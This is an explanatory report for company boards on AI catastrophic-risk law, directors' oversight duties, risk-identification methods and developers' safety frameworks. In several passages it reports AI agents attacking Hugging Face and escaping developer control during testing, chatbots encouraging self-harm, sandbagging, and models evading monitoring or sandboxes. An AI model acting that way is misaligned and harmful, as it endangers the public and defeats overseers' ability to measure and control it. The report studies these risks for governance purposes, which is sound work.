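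The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, with the same thresholds for deaths, damage, computing power and revenue. Its procedural requirements are stricter. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe that one has occurred. It must also describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in its framework, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, will collect the reports and may write further rules. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with that office to operate a frontier model in the state.

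Congress could override both state laws, and SB 53 by its own terms doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a later Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. For now, directors should treat California's law as binding and New York's as imminent. If the Senate draft became law, the state lists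 would no longer apply and directors would face a broader duty.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is one accepted way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still satisfy the Act by other means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused.

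The code's safety and security chapter specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation, which has no counterpart in the American statutes, means strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

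A signatory must then look for risks that the code does not specify. It lists the dangers its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using what it knows about the model, similar models and past incidents. The code's suggested examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, and the concentration of power. The signatory analyses each danger and decides whether it is a systemic risk. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model, but the code sets no minimum number of deaths.

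| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction; unsupervised cyberattacks and certain serious crimes; evading control | The same | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
| Threshold of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The same | No number; significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale |
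| Must the developer look beyond the list? | No | No | Yes |
| Who enforces | State Attorney General | State Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Code voluntary; the Act's duties in force, with fines since August 2026 |

The American statutes allow a developer to consider risks beyond those they name, but they may discourage it from including those risks in its published framework. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty, so adding a promise about emotional dependence, for example, gives a prosecutor another possible violation to pursue. The developer could reply that the law covers only the parts about catastrophic risk. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and left its older safety policy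 in place as a voluntary document.

### Sixty separate conversations

Suppose that over a year a chatbot encourages 60 distressed users to harm themselves, each in a private conversation, and all 60 die or are seriously injured. The case almost certainly falls outside SB 53 and, for the same reasons, the RAISE Act, even though the total exceeds California's threshold of 50.

The statute's requirement of a single incident is one obstacle, because 60 conversations with different people in different months look like 60 incidents. A plaintiff could reply that the incident was the release of one defective version of the model. This argument has some chance because the statute does not define "incident", and it would be stronger if the harm began the day after an update.

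The list of conduct in SB 53 is a harder obstacle. The chatbot did not help with a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Encouraging suicide is a crime in California, but it is separate from murder, and SB 53 does not list it. The remaining possibility is that the model evaded its developer's control. A chatbot that gives a terrible answer has failed to behave as its developer wanted, but it is still under the developer's control, because the developer can correct or withdraw it as soon as somebody notices. If every bad answer counted as evading control, the rest of the list would be unnecessary.

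The European code's category of harmful manipulation probably does not cover a model that drifts into agreeing with a despairing user, because the model is not strategically targeting a population. But the code gives public mental health as an example of a risk to consider, so a signatory has to examine the possibility of such harm. It might still decide that the risk is not systemic, because a much weaker chatbot could do the same damage. The best reply is that people confide more in a capable model, which is also better at holding a long and persuasive conversation. Either way, the company has to assess the evidence, and if its model was directly or indirectly involved in even one death, it must report the death within ten days of learning of the connection.

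Harm spread over many conversations falls outside SB 53, but other laws reach it without listing catastrophes. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General alleged that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence while the company falsely assures users that it is safe. The legal grounds include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Such penalties add up when the harm occurs across many conversations. California's separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide.

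Neither the Hugging Face attack nor the chatbot self-harm case meets SB 53's threshold. The attack involved conduct the statute lists but caused too little harm, while the self-harm case involves enough harm but no listed conduct. A company that used the statute as its whole list of risks would watch for attacks like the one at Hugging Face but could miss chatbot self-harm until it was sued.

### From business risk to compliance risk

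A claim that directors failed in their duty of oversight has usually needed a violation of positive law, which the SolarWinds stockholders could not show. A breach of SB 53 can be that violation. In 2025, an American developer that skipped a planned test of whether its model could help with biological weapons was, in most circumstances, making a business decision. A large developer that skips the same test today breaks the statute if its published framework promised the test. The danger to the public is the same, but the directors can no longer defend the omission simply as a matter of judgment. Stanford Law School argues that, for companies SB 53 covers, the board's duty is grounded in statutory compliance, so a stockholder need not infer that duty from how the business is organised. No court has yet ruled on this.

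The inference has limits because SB 53 prescribes a procedure. A developer must publish a framework, follow it, report certain events and tell the truth. According to the statute's preamble, collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no operative clause requires them to take it. A company could set poor thresholds, disclose them clearly, follow them and still contribute to a disaster without violating the framework rules. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made a similar complaint in February 2026 while accusing OpenAI of breaking the law. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

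The dispute behind that remark concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had released and rated as highly capable at hacking. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required additional safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI said the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. The group replied that a company unsure what its rules meant should have clarified them before the release. Such ambiguity was harmless when the policy was voluntary, but it can now determine whether a company has broken the law.

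A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This weakens the oversight claim. A stockholder has to show that proper oversight would have prevented the loss, and Arlen argued that this is easier when the law requires directors to stop what the company is doing. Directors who discover that staff are skipping a test can either insist on it or lawfully remove it from the framework for future models, so the stockholder would have to persuade a judge that the directors would have kept the test.

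SB 53's penalties are also small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. New York's law will allow $3 million for repeat violations and will also give private parties no right to sue. Under the test that Arlen drew from the Delaware cases, a legal risk is mission-critical when breaking the law could damage revenue for years, and SB 53's fines could not do that. The AI Act comes closer, because the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is up to $600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which resembles closing a factory. And because the Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks as well as document them, it is nearer to a duty to prevent the harm.

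In California, laws older and broader than SB 53 may pose the greater legal danger. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, misled the public about how strictly it supervised its tests, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. Four days earlier, several nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair-competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive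 Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order, whereas SB 53 would give the nonprofits no remedy. An order restricting development could hurt a developer far more than a fine. No court has ruled on either complaint, but directors can reasonably conclude that loss of control during internal testing is already a legal risk, whether or not any single escape meets SB 53's definitions.

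### What a charter adds

Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work) "benefits all of humanity".

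A charter's stated purpose matters most when a disaster harms the public but not the stockholders. If a model contributed to a disaster in a country where the developer had no assets and few customers, and sales elsewhere kept rising, the directors of an ordinary company could treat the disaster as tragic but marginal to the business. Directors whose charter commits them to the benefit of humanity couldn't easily do the same, because for them a public catastrophe is mission-critical even when the shares do well.

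The charter is good authority for putting catastrophe on the board's list, but it gives little support for any particular decision about it. Directors have to balance the purpose against profit, so they may sometimes let profit win. The purpose is also broad enough to justify almost anything. A board could sincerely decide that humanity benefits if a careful company stays ahead of careless ones, and accept a large risk for that reason.

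OpenAI's position is stricter. In October 2025, California and Delaware officials agreed to its restructuring on terms that require the operating company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because a funding round depended on it would be relying on a reason the company had promised to exclude.

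Enforcement is much weaker than these purposes suggest. Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to members of the public merely because the company affects them or because they would share in the stated benefit. Victims of a catastrophe might sue for their injuries, but not for the directors' failure to balance competing interests. Only stockholders can bring that claim, and only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For a company worth $500 billion, going public would therefore lower the required holding from $10 billion to $2 million.

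Such an investor would probably still lose. The directors satisfy the law if their decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that a person of sound judgment could approve. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance interests does not count as bad faith when the directors had no conflict, so they would rarely owe damages. Stockholders are also an odd choice to protect the public, since they may gain from the risk.

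Whoever can replace the directors has more practical power. At Anthropic that is mainly the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters after the share sale. At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the operating company's directors, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the foundation as a charity. California's Attorney General also signed a binding agreement with OpenAI that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general supervises its purpose in that way. If its trustees and larger stockholders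 did not act, nobody else could sue over whether its directors had struck the right balance.

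## Listing the candidate risks and testing them

A board takes the first risks on its list from statutes and the company's charter, and staff have to find the rest. They can review how people use the company's models, what the models can do, or what has already gone wrong. A company that uses only one of these methods will miss whole classes of risk.

### By use, by capability and by past incident

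A developer can start with how its AI is used. Staff ask who relies on the chatbot, the coding agent, the interface that other businesses build on and the company's own research, and how each could hurt those people. Product teams know a lot about this and will think of harms, such as a deleted database or bad advice to a teenager, that people looking for catastrophes tend to overlook.

But people use general-purpose models for things the developer never planned. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The problem is worst for the business interface, because the developer's customers decide what to build on it. There is also no standard way to record which products depend on which, so risks can go unnoticed where one company's software connects to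 another's. A list of uses also leaves out dangers that arise before anyone uses the model, such as theft of an unreleased model.

Developers can search for risks by capability, listing what the model could do regardless of who uses it. A model that can find unknown flaws in software can do so through the chatbot, the coding agent or a customer's product, so one entry covers them all. Most developers' safety frameworks rely on this method, which can identify misuse that nobody has yet attempted. It is much worse at identifying harm that takes little ability, such as a chatbot agreeing with a despairing user. Ziosi and colleagues also find that the frameworks address what a model has access to and where it runs less systematically, even though a mediocre model with the password to a hospital's servers may be more dangerous than a highly capable one without it.

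Past incidents are the best evidence that a kind of harm can happen, though records of them can't include disasters that have yet to happen. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are public collections of reported harms. Many such databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or the most severe. A developer's own records are better evidence about its own products. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy the Californian and European rules, lists automated monitoring, warnings from employees, users' support tickets and press reports among the ways the company learns of possible safety incidents.

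OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a list of products sold to customers would have missed the danger. A list of capabilities would have included it, because OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack. A product team would expect self-harm linked to chatbots, but a search by capability would probably miss it. Finding the risk of a biological attack requires a search by capability, since no developer sells a product for that purpose and there is no past attack of that kind to learn from.

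The Frontier Model Forum also advises analysts to work in two directions. They start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model might help cause it. They also start from what the model can do and ask what harm might follow. Any path they find in both directions deserves a close look.

### Looking for risks nobody has listed

Once the company has its own list, it can check the list against a public catalogue such as the MIT AI Risk Repository. Staff go through the catalogue and mark each entry as already on the list, irrelevant for a stated reason, or missing. MITRE's ATLAS, which catalogues methods of attacking AI systems, is useful in the same way for coding agents and business interfaces. Catalogues contain only what somebody has already thought of, and Ziosi and colleagues pass on a warning that they can give a misleading sense of completeness.

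Older industries have methods for identifying failures that nobody has seen before. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a group takes each thing a system should do and imagines how it could go wrong, guided by words such as "no", "more" and "less". Suppose a coding agent should delete a customer's temporary files. "No" suggests an agent that deletes nothing and reports success, "more" suggests one that also deletes the customer's records, and "less" suggests one that stops halfway and leaves the system unusable. The group then looks for the causes and consequences of each failure.

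The structured what-if technique is looser. A group works from prompts such as timing and amount, and asks, for example, what would happen if the company updated its model on the night a customer was closing its books, or if ten thousand copies of an agent made the same mistake at once. In failure mode and effects analysis, staff go through the parts of a system and ask how each could fail and what would follow. For an AI developer, the parts would include the training data, the model, the filters that block dangerous requests and the software that monitors agents. A fishbone analysis works backwards from a disaster. The group writes the disaster, such as "our model helped to start an epidemic", at the head of a fish-shaped diagram and draws the possible causes as its bones.

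These methods suit a bounded system that behaves predictably, such as a chemical plant. The purpose of a general-purpose model is much harder to state than the purpose of a valve, so it is harder to list the ways the model might depart from it. Fishbone analysis is also poorly suited to causes that reinforce one another, as when competing developers each cut testing because the others have. Some researchers therefore suggest starting from the model's abilities, knowledge and access rather than from its parts. Whichever method it uses, a group can identify only the risks its members know enough to imagine, so it needs people from outside the company, including specialists in the field where the harm would occur. The Frontier Model Forum also mentions tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how an emergency might unfold.

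In 2023, OpenAI's first framework set up a separate workstream for "unknown unknowns". This is sensible, because staff who test for known dangers all day have little time to look for new ones.

### OpenAI's five criteria

A thorough search may produce a hundred candidates, so the company needs a way to choose among them. The most explicit published criteria are the five in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A risk must meet all five before OpenAI makes the capability behind it a tracked category, with thresholds and required testing.

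| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What it screens out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a causal path from advanced AI to a severe harm | Fears with no worked-out path |
| Measurable | Tests exist, or the company can build them, that closely track the potential for the harm | Dangers nobody knows how to test for |
| Severe | The harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Most accidents, lawsuits and commercial losses |
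| Net new | Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that little expertise using the tools of 2021 | Harm that is already easy without advanced AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible could prevent it once it is under way | Slow harm that society still has time to correct |

OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, hundreds of billions of dollars, is at least two hundred times that of California's statute, which starts at $1 billion of property damage. OpenAI explains that it wants the gravest risks to get attention in proportion to their size, and that other safeguards deal with lesser harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses California's figures instead, so the company has two definitions of severe harm, and a risk can meet one but not the other.

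For example, OpenAI used to test how persuasive its models were, and recent models had already reached its "medium" level of risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI dropped the category from its 2025 framework, saying that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not specify which one it failed. The most likely one is severity, because OpenAI referred to its definition of severe harm in the same sentence. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, agreed with OpenAI that persuasion partly needs a response from society as a whole but denied that this excused the company from studying it as a severe risk. OpenAI has since brought back harmful manipulation in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, because the European code requires signatories to assess it, and calls its approach there "exploratory".

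Whether a risk counts as "net new" depends heavily on what the company compares its model with. OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 is stricter than it looks because it captures small increases that build up over many models. If ten successive models each raise the chance of some attack by 5%, none looks important beside the one before, but together they raise the chance by more than 60%. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and a developer that compares each model with whatever its rivals already sell can miss it. OpenAI is not fully protected either, because a separate clause lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, although it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

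For a board, the bigger problem with "net new" is that a harm that isn't new can still ruin a company. For example, attorneys general and bereaved families can sue over advice that a much weaker chatbot might also have given.

The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable excludes gradual damage, such as people losing the habit of checking a machine's answers. Slow harm that nothing could reverse does count as irremediable, but directors would have to know in advance that no remedy would work, which usually becomes clear late.

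The Frontier Model Forum's list is shorter. The Forum thinks a risk belongs in a safety framework if the model makes the harm more likely than existing tools do, the harm would be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it might be immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means serious harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage, about a tenth of OpenAI's figure. The Forum says explicitly that a risk can be both credible and unlikely, so a director who strikes biological attack off the list because "it will almost certainly never happen" has misread the test.

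### The trouble with "measurable"

Meta's criteria are that a risk be plausible, catastrophic, net new and irreparable, according to a comparison of developers' frameworks by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its own list, so it seems to have taken these four criteria, more or less, and added measurability, which is not among the Forum's features either.

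Adding it makes sense because a safety framework relies on thresholds, and a promise to stop when a model reaches a certain level is useless if nobody can tell when it has. California law can now hold a developer to such a promise. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the tracked categories as areas where the company has "mature evaluations".

Unlike the other four criteria, which describe the danger, this one describes the state of the company's testing. A developer that has never paid for a test of some risk will find it hard to measure, and may then leave it off the list used to decide what gets tested, so that the least understood dangers end up with the weakest rules.

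OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons shows how this can happen. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its tracked categories and gave two kinds of reason. One is that an attacker would need fissile material and specialised equipment, which affects how plausible the harm is. The other is that nobody can study nuclear weapons fully without access to classified information, which makes testing harder but doesn't make the weapons less destructive. OpenAI placed them in its "research categories", where it promises to study how the harm might occur and to develop better tests. But a research category has no threshold at which OpenAI must halt development.

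Another research category is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in tests than it would in real use. A model that can do this makes every other risk harder to measure, including the tracked ones. OpenAI responds by either finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. For any risk it can't measure, a developer could likewise assume the worst case it can't rule out and act on that assumption.

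OpenAI has acted on inconclusive tests of a risk it does measure. In August 2026 it announced that early tests of Astra, a model it had not yet released, meant that it "cannot rule out" the highest level of hacking ability (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of it as an agent. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% and reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the five criteria may change. A company that can take such measures on inconclusive tests can also act on a risk it has no test for.

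Another option is to ask for an argument instead of a score. Some safety-critical industries require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced training run of a certain kind, and described full safety cases as a goal to work towards. It acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The advantage for directors is that in a safety case a missing test is a reason not to go ahead, whereas under OpenAI's criteria it is a reason not to track the risk.

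A board should ask how bad a risk could be before it asks whether anyone can measure it. If the risk is serious and no test exists, the company should assign someone to develop one, and the board should know what staff are assuming about the risk until then.

### A worked example

OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum designed their criteria to identify catastrophic risks. The criteria do not show which risks would cost the company the most or could put it out of business, so the board also needs at least rough figures. The figures below are invented, for a fictional developer that would fail if it lost $30 billion. Risk managers call the amount a company can lose without endangering its stability or long-term goals its risk-bearing capacity.

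| Risk (invented figures) | Yearly probability | Loss to company | Loss to public | Expected company loss | Expected public loss | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice to users | 60% | $1bn | $2bn | $0.6bn | $1.2bn | 0 |
| Major cyberattack using the model | 5% | $5bn | $50bn | $0.25bn | $2.5bn | 0 |
| Biological attack | 0.1% | $30bn | $2,000bn | $0.03bn | $2bn | 0.1% |
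| Loss of control of internal agents | 0.2% | $30bn | $1,000bn | $0.06bn | $2bn | 0.2% |
| Trust scandal | 10% | $8bn | nil | $0.8bn | nil | 0 |

An expected loss is the probability multiplied by the loss. The trust scandal has the largest expected loss to the company, at $0.8 billion a year. The cyberattack has the largest expected loss to the public, at $2.5 billion, and the scandal has the smallest. Loss of control has the highest chance of ruining the company, followed by the biological attack. No other risk could ruin it. Even if the harmful advice, the cyberattack and the scandal all happened in the same year, they would cost the company $14 billion, and it would survive.

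The biological attack ranks last by expected loss to the company because a company can lose no more than it has. The attack costs the public $2,000 billion and the developer $30 billion, so the developer bears 1.5% of the damage, whereas it bears all the damage from the trust scandal. A finance department that ranks risks by expected cost to the company will therefore put catastrophes near the bottom, even if its calculations are correct.

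A cyberattack on this scale, at $50 billion, would also fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, although it would meet the Forum's. A board that used OpenAI's bar to draw up its own list could have screened out the risk with the largest expected cost to the public. (OpenAI does track hacking, because it can foresee much worse attacks than this one.)

All this depends on the probabilities, which nobody knows. The Frontier Model Forum notes that when developers put numbers on such risks, they often rely on experts rather than historical data. The probability for loss of control is probably the least reliable of the five, so a useful test is to see what changes if it is ten times too high or too low.

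| Yearly probability of loss of control | Place by expected company loss | Place by expected public loss | Place by chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | Fifth ($0.006bn) | Fourth ($0.2bn) | Second (0.02%) |
| 0.2% | Fourth ($0.06bn) | Joint second ($2bn) | First (0.2%) |
| 2% | Joint second ($0.6bn) | First ($20bn) | First (2%) |

The trust scandal stays first by expected company loss throughout. The annual probability of loss of control would have to reach about 2.7% to change that. The ranking by public loss is far more sensitive, since loss of control passes the cyberattack once its probability rises from 0.2% to just over 0.25%. No expert can tell those two probabilities apart, so this evidence does not justify ranking the cyberattack first.

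The ranking by chance of ruin is in between. If loss of control is less than half as likely as the staff thought, the biological attack takes first place. But these two remain the only risks that can destroy the company, whatever their order, provided the estimates of the losses are roughly right. If the company could survive a loss of $31 billion, the last column would contain only zeros, so the board should test the $30 billion limit as hard as it tests the probabilities. The limit depends on things that change, such as the company's cash, its commitments to suppliers and whether investors would lend to it after a disaster.

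Ziosi and colleagues report that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. The invented developer in the example has a one in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a biological attack that costs $2,000 billion. Directors who saw this risk listed as an expected company loss of $0.03 billion might well overlook it.

Harmful advice is by far the most likely of the risks, but it does not come first in any of the rankings. Somebody should manage it every day, though on these figures the board need not spend much time on it. That conclusion assumes that each case of harmful advice is a separate problem.

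### Counting the products that one failure would hit

The five rows of the example present the risks as independent. But when a company's products share a model, one fault can cause several of the losses at once. A common-cause test counts how many products a single failure would affect.

Suppose that in one case in a hundred, the harmful advice comes from a flaw in the shared model that engineers can't repair. The developer has to withdraw the model from every product and loses $30 billion in business. Harmful advice then has a 0.6% chance of ruining the company each year (one hundredth of 60%), three times the chance from loss of control. It is now the risk most likely to destroy the company, although it had seemed unable to do so. Yet its expected company loss rises only from $0.6 billion to about $0.77 billion, still below that of the trust scandal.

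To carry out the test, staff can draw a grid with a row for each of the company's products and a column for each thing those products depend on: the model, the filters, the monitoring software, the isolated environments in which agents run, and the data centres. They mark each dependence and count the marks in each column. The row for the business interface needs particular care because it may represent thousands of products that other firms built. Staff then ask what would happen in each marked product if the shared part failed.

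Safeguards belong in the grid too. OpenAI observes that it can reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, so most releases need few new ones. But a trick that defeats a reused safeguard may work on every release that relies on it. Sharing can also make estimates of combined failure rates too low. If a filter and a monitor each miss one dangerous request in a hundred, and their misses are independent, together they let through one in 10,000. But if both run on the same model, a request that gets past one may also get past the other, and the true figure could be close to one in a hundred.

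Some failures would weaken the company's ability to notice other failures. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model able to hack and to act alone for long periods might get around the company's isolated test environments or its monitoring, which would compromise its ability to track and reduce every other risk. On a list of products, such a failure might appear only under internal research. In the grid, its column would have a mark in every row, because all the products rely on that monitoring in some way.

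### Signs of a bad process

Directors seldom see the search itself. They see a list, and have to judge from it how well the staff searched.

A developer may have copied its list from a competitor. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of copying, because the frameworks of all the Frontier Model Forum's members cover at least two of the same three areas, and the members may be right to include them. A list with nothing specific to the company is better evidence. If a developer earns most of its money from companion chatbots, and its list includes weapons and hacking but not emotional dependence, somebody probably started from another company's document. Copying a rival's tests, as OpenAI partly did with Meta's, is much less concerning, since the company still has to apply them to its own products. It should also be able to explain how it applied them. According to the Future of Life Institute,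 Google's 2025 framework attributes its choice of risks to "early research" and describes no formal method. Google may have had a good method, but a director who had only that document could not tell.

A single score for each risk is another bad sign. If staff in the worked example had added the company's expected loss to the public's, the cyberattack would have come first with $2.75 billion and the trust scandal last with $0.8 billion. The directors would not have seen the chance of ruin or learned that the scandal is the most expensive risk for the company. They should ask to see each risk's possible effects on the company's finances, the public and the company's survival in separate columns, even when the figures are poor.

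The most telling sign may be the lack of a record of the candidates the company rejected. Ziosi and colleagues say that a risk register should state its assumptions, how staff identified the risks, and how the list has changed. For each rejected candidate, it should also give the reason, the person who decided, and the evidence that would reopen the question. OpenAI's explanation of why it moved nuclear weapons to a research category is a fair model because readers can dispute each point. Its explanation of the persuasion decision is harder to dispute because it doesn't state the criterion.

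Such a record also protects directors if stockholders later demand the board's papers. Setting a risk aside for a mistaken reason usually suggests that the directors were careless, but if the papers never mention the risk, that can count as evidence of bad faith.

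## Which risks the laboratories track

A board can check its own list of risks against the lists that other developers publish. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a voluntary policy that describes the risks the company considers gravest, and a legal document that explains how it complies with the law. Anthropic's are the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the *Frontier Compliance Framework*, and OpenAI's are the *Preparedness Framework* and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has one main document, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

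In the table, "threshold" means the developer has described a capability level at which it will take a specific action, such as adding safeguards. "Watched" means the developer names and studies the risk but has not set such a level. "Exploratory" is the developers' own word for a level they expect to change.

| Risk | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
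|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold, plus an earlier warning level |
| Nuclear and radiological | Absent | Threshold | Watched | Watched | Threshold, plus an earlier warning level |
| Cyber | Absent | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| AI research automation | Threshold | Not in the announced list | Threshold | Threshold, under loss of control | Threshold |
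| Loss of control | Threshold | Threshold | Watched | Threshold, mostly exploratory | Earlier warning level, shared with research automation |
| Manipulation | Absent | Not in the announced list | Absent | Watched | Threshold, exploratory |
| Other | Automated research in fields such as energy and weapons | None announced | Sandbagging (watched) | None | None |

OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, so a board should look for a later version before relying on that column.

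Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for hacking, but its compliance framework, as Anthropic describes it, has tiers for cyber offence. In a policy proposal published in June, Anthropic (2026) also asked for laws that would make developers test for offensive cyber operations. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company cited its Mythos Preview model, which had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. Comparing only the voluntary policies would therefore greatly overstate how much Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about hacking.

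### Why each developer chose its list

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its list is short because it wants its voluntary policy to stay focused on the few risks it prioritises most. The policy doesn't adequately explain why hacking is missing. A cyberattack that disabled power grids in several countries could destabilise global systems, though Anthropic may think cyberattacks are unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

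The threshold for automated research in Anthropic's policy covers any field in which rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, including energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, on the grounds that progress there could quickly bring on all the other threats and that the field is easier to assess than the others. Ease of measurement therefore affects what Anthropic tests, while at OpenAI it helps determine which risks are listed at all, since "measurable" is one of the company's five criteria.

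OpenAI tracks AI research because a sudden acceleration in it would be hard to follow and perhaps impossible to reverse. It groups biological and chemical weapons together. It gives priority to biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm, and it uses the results as indicators for both.

Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. It tracks models' ability to do AI research because automating this research could reduce society's ability to manage every other AI risk.

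In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels", which apply earlier than its main thresholds and are meant to cover harm that is "significant" but not "severe". (OpenAI uses "tracked" for a higher level of danger, applying it to its most serious categories.) Google has set one level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models that might evade oversight, but none so far for hacking or manipulation.

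The lower levels could matter a great deal to a board. A biological attack that killed 60 people would exceed California's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's. Google's new level might cover it, but Google gives no number for "significant" or "severe", so an outsider can't be sure.

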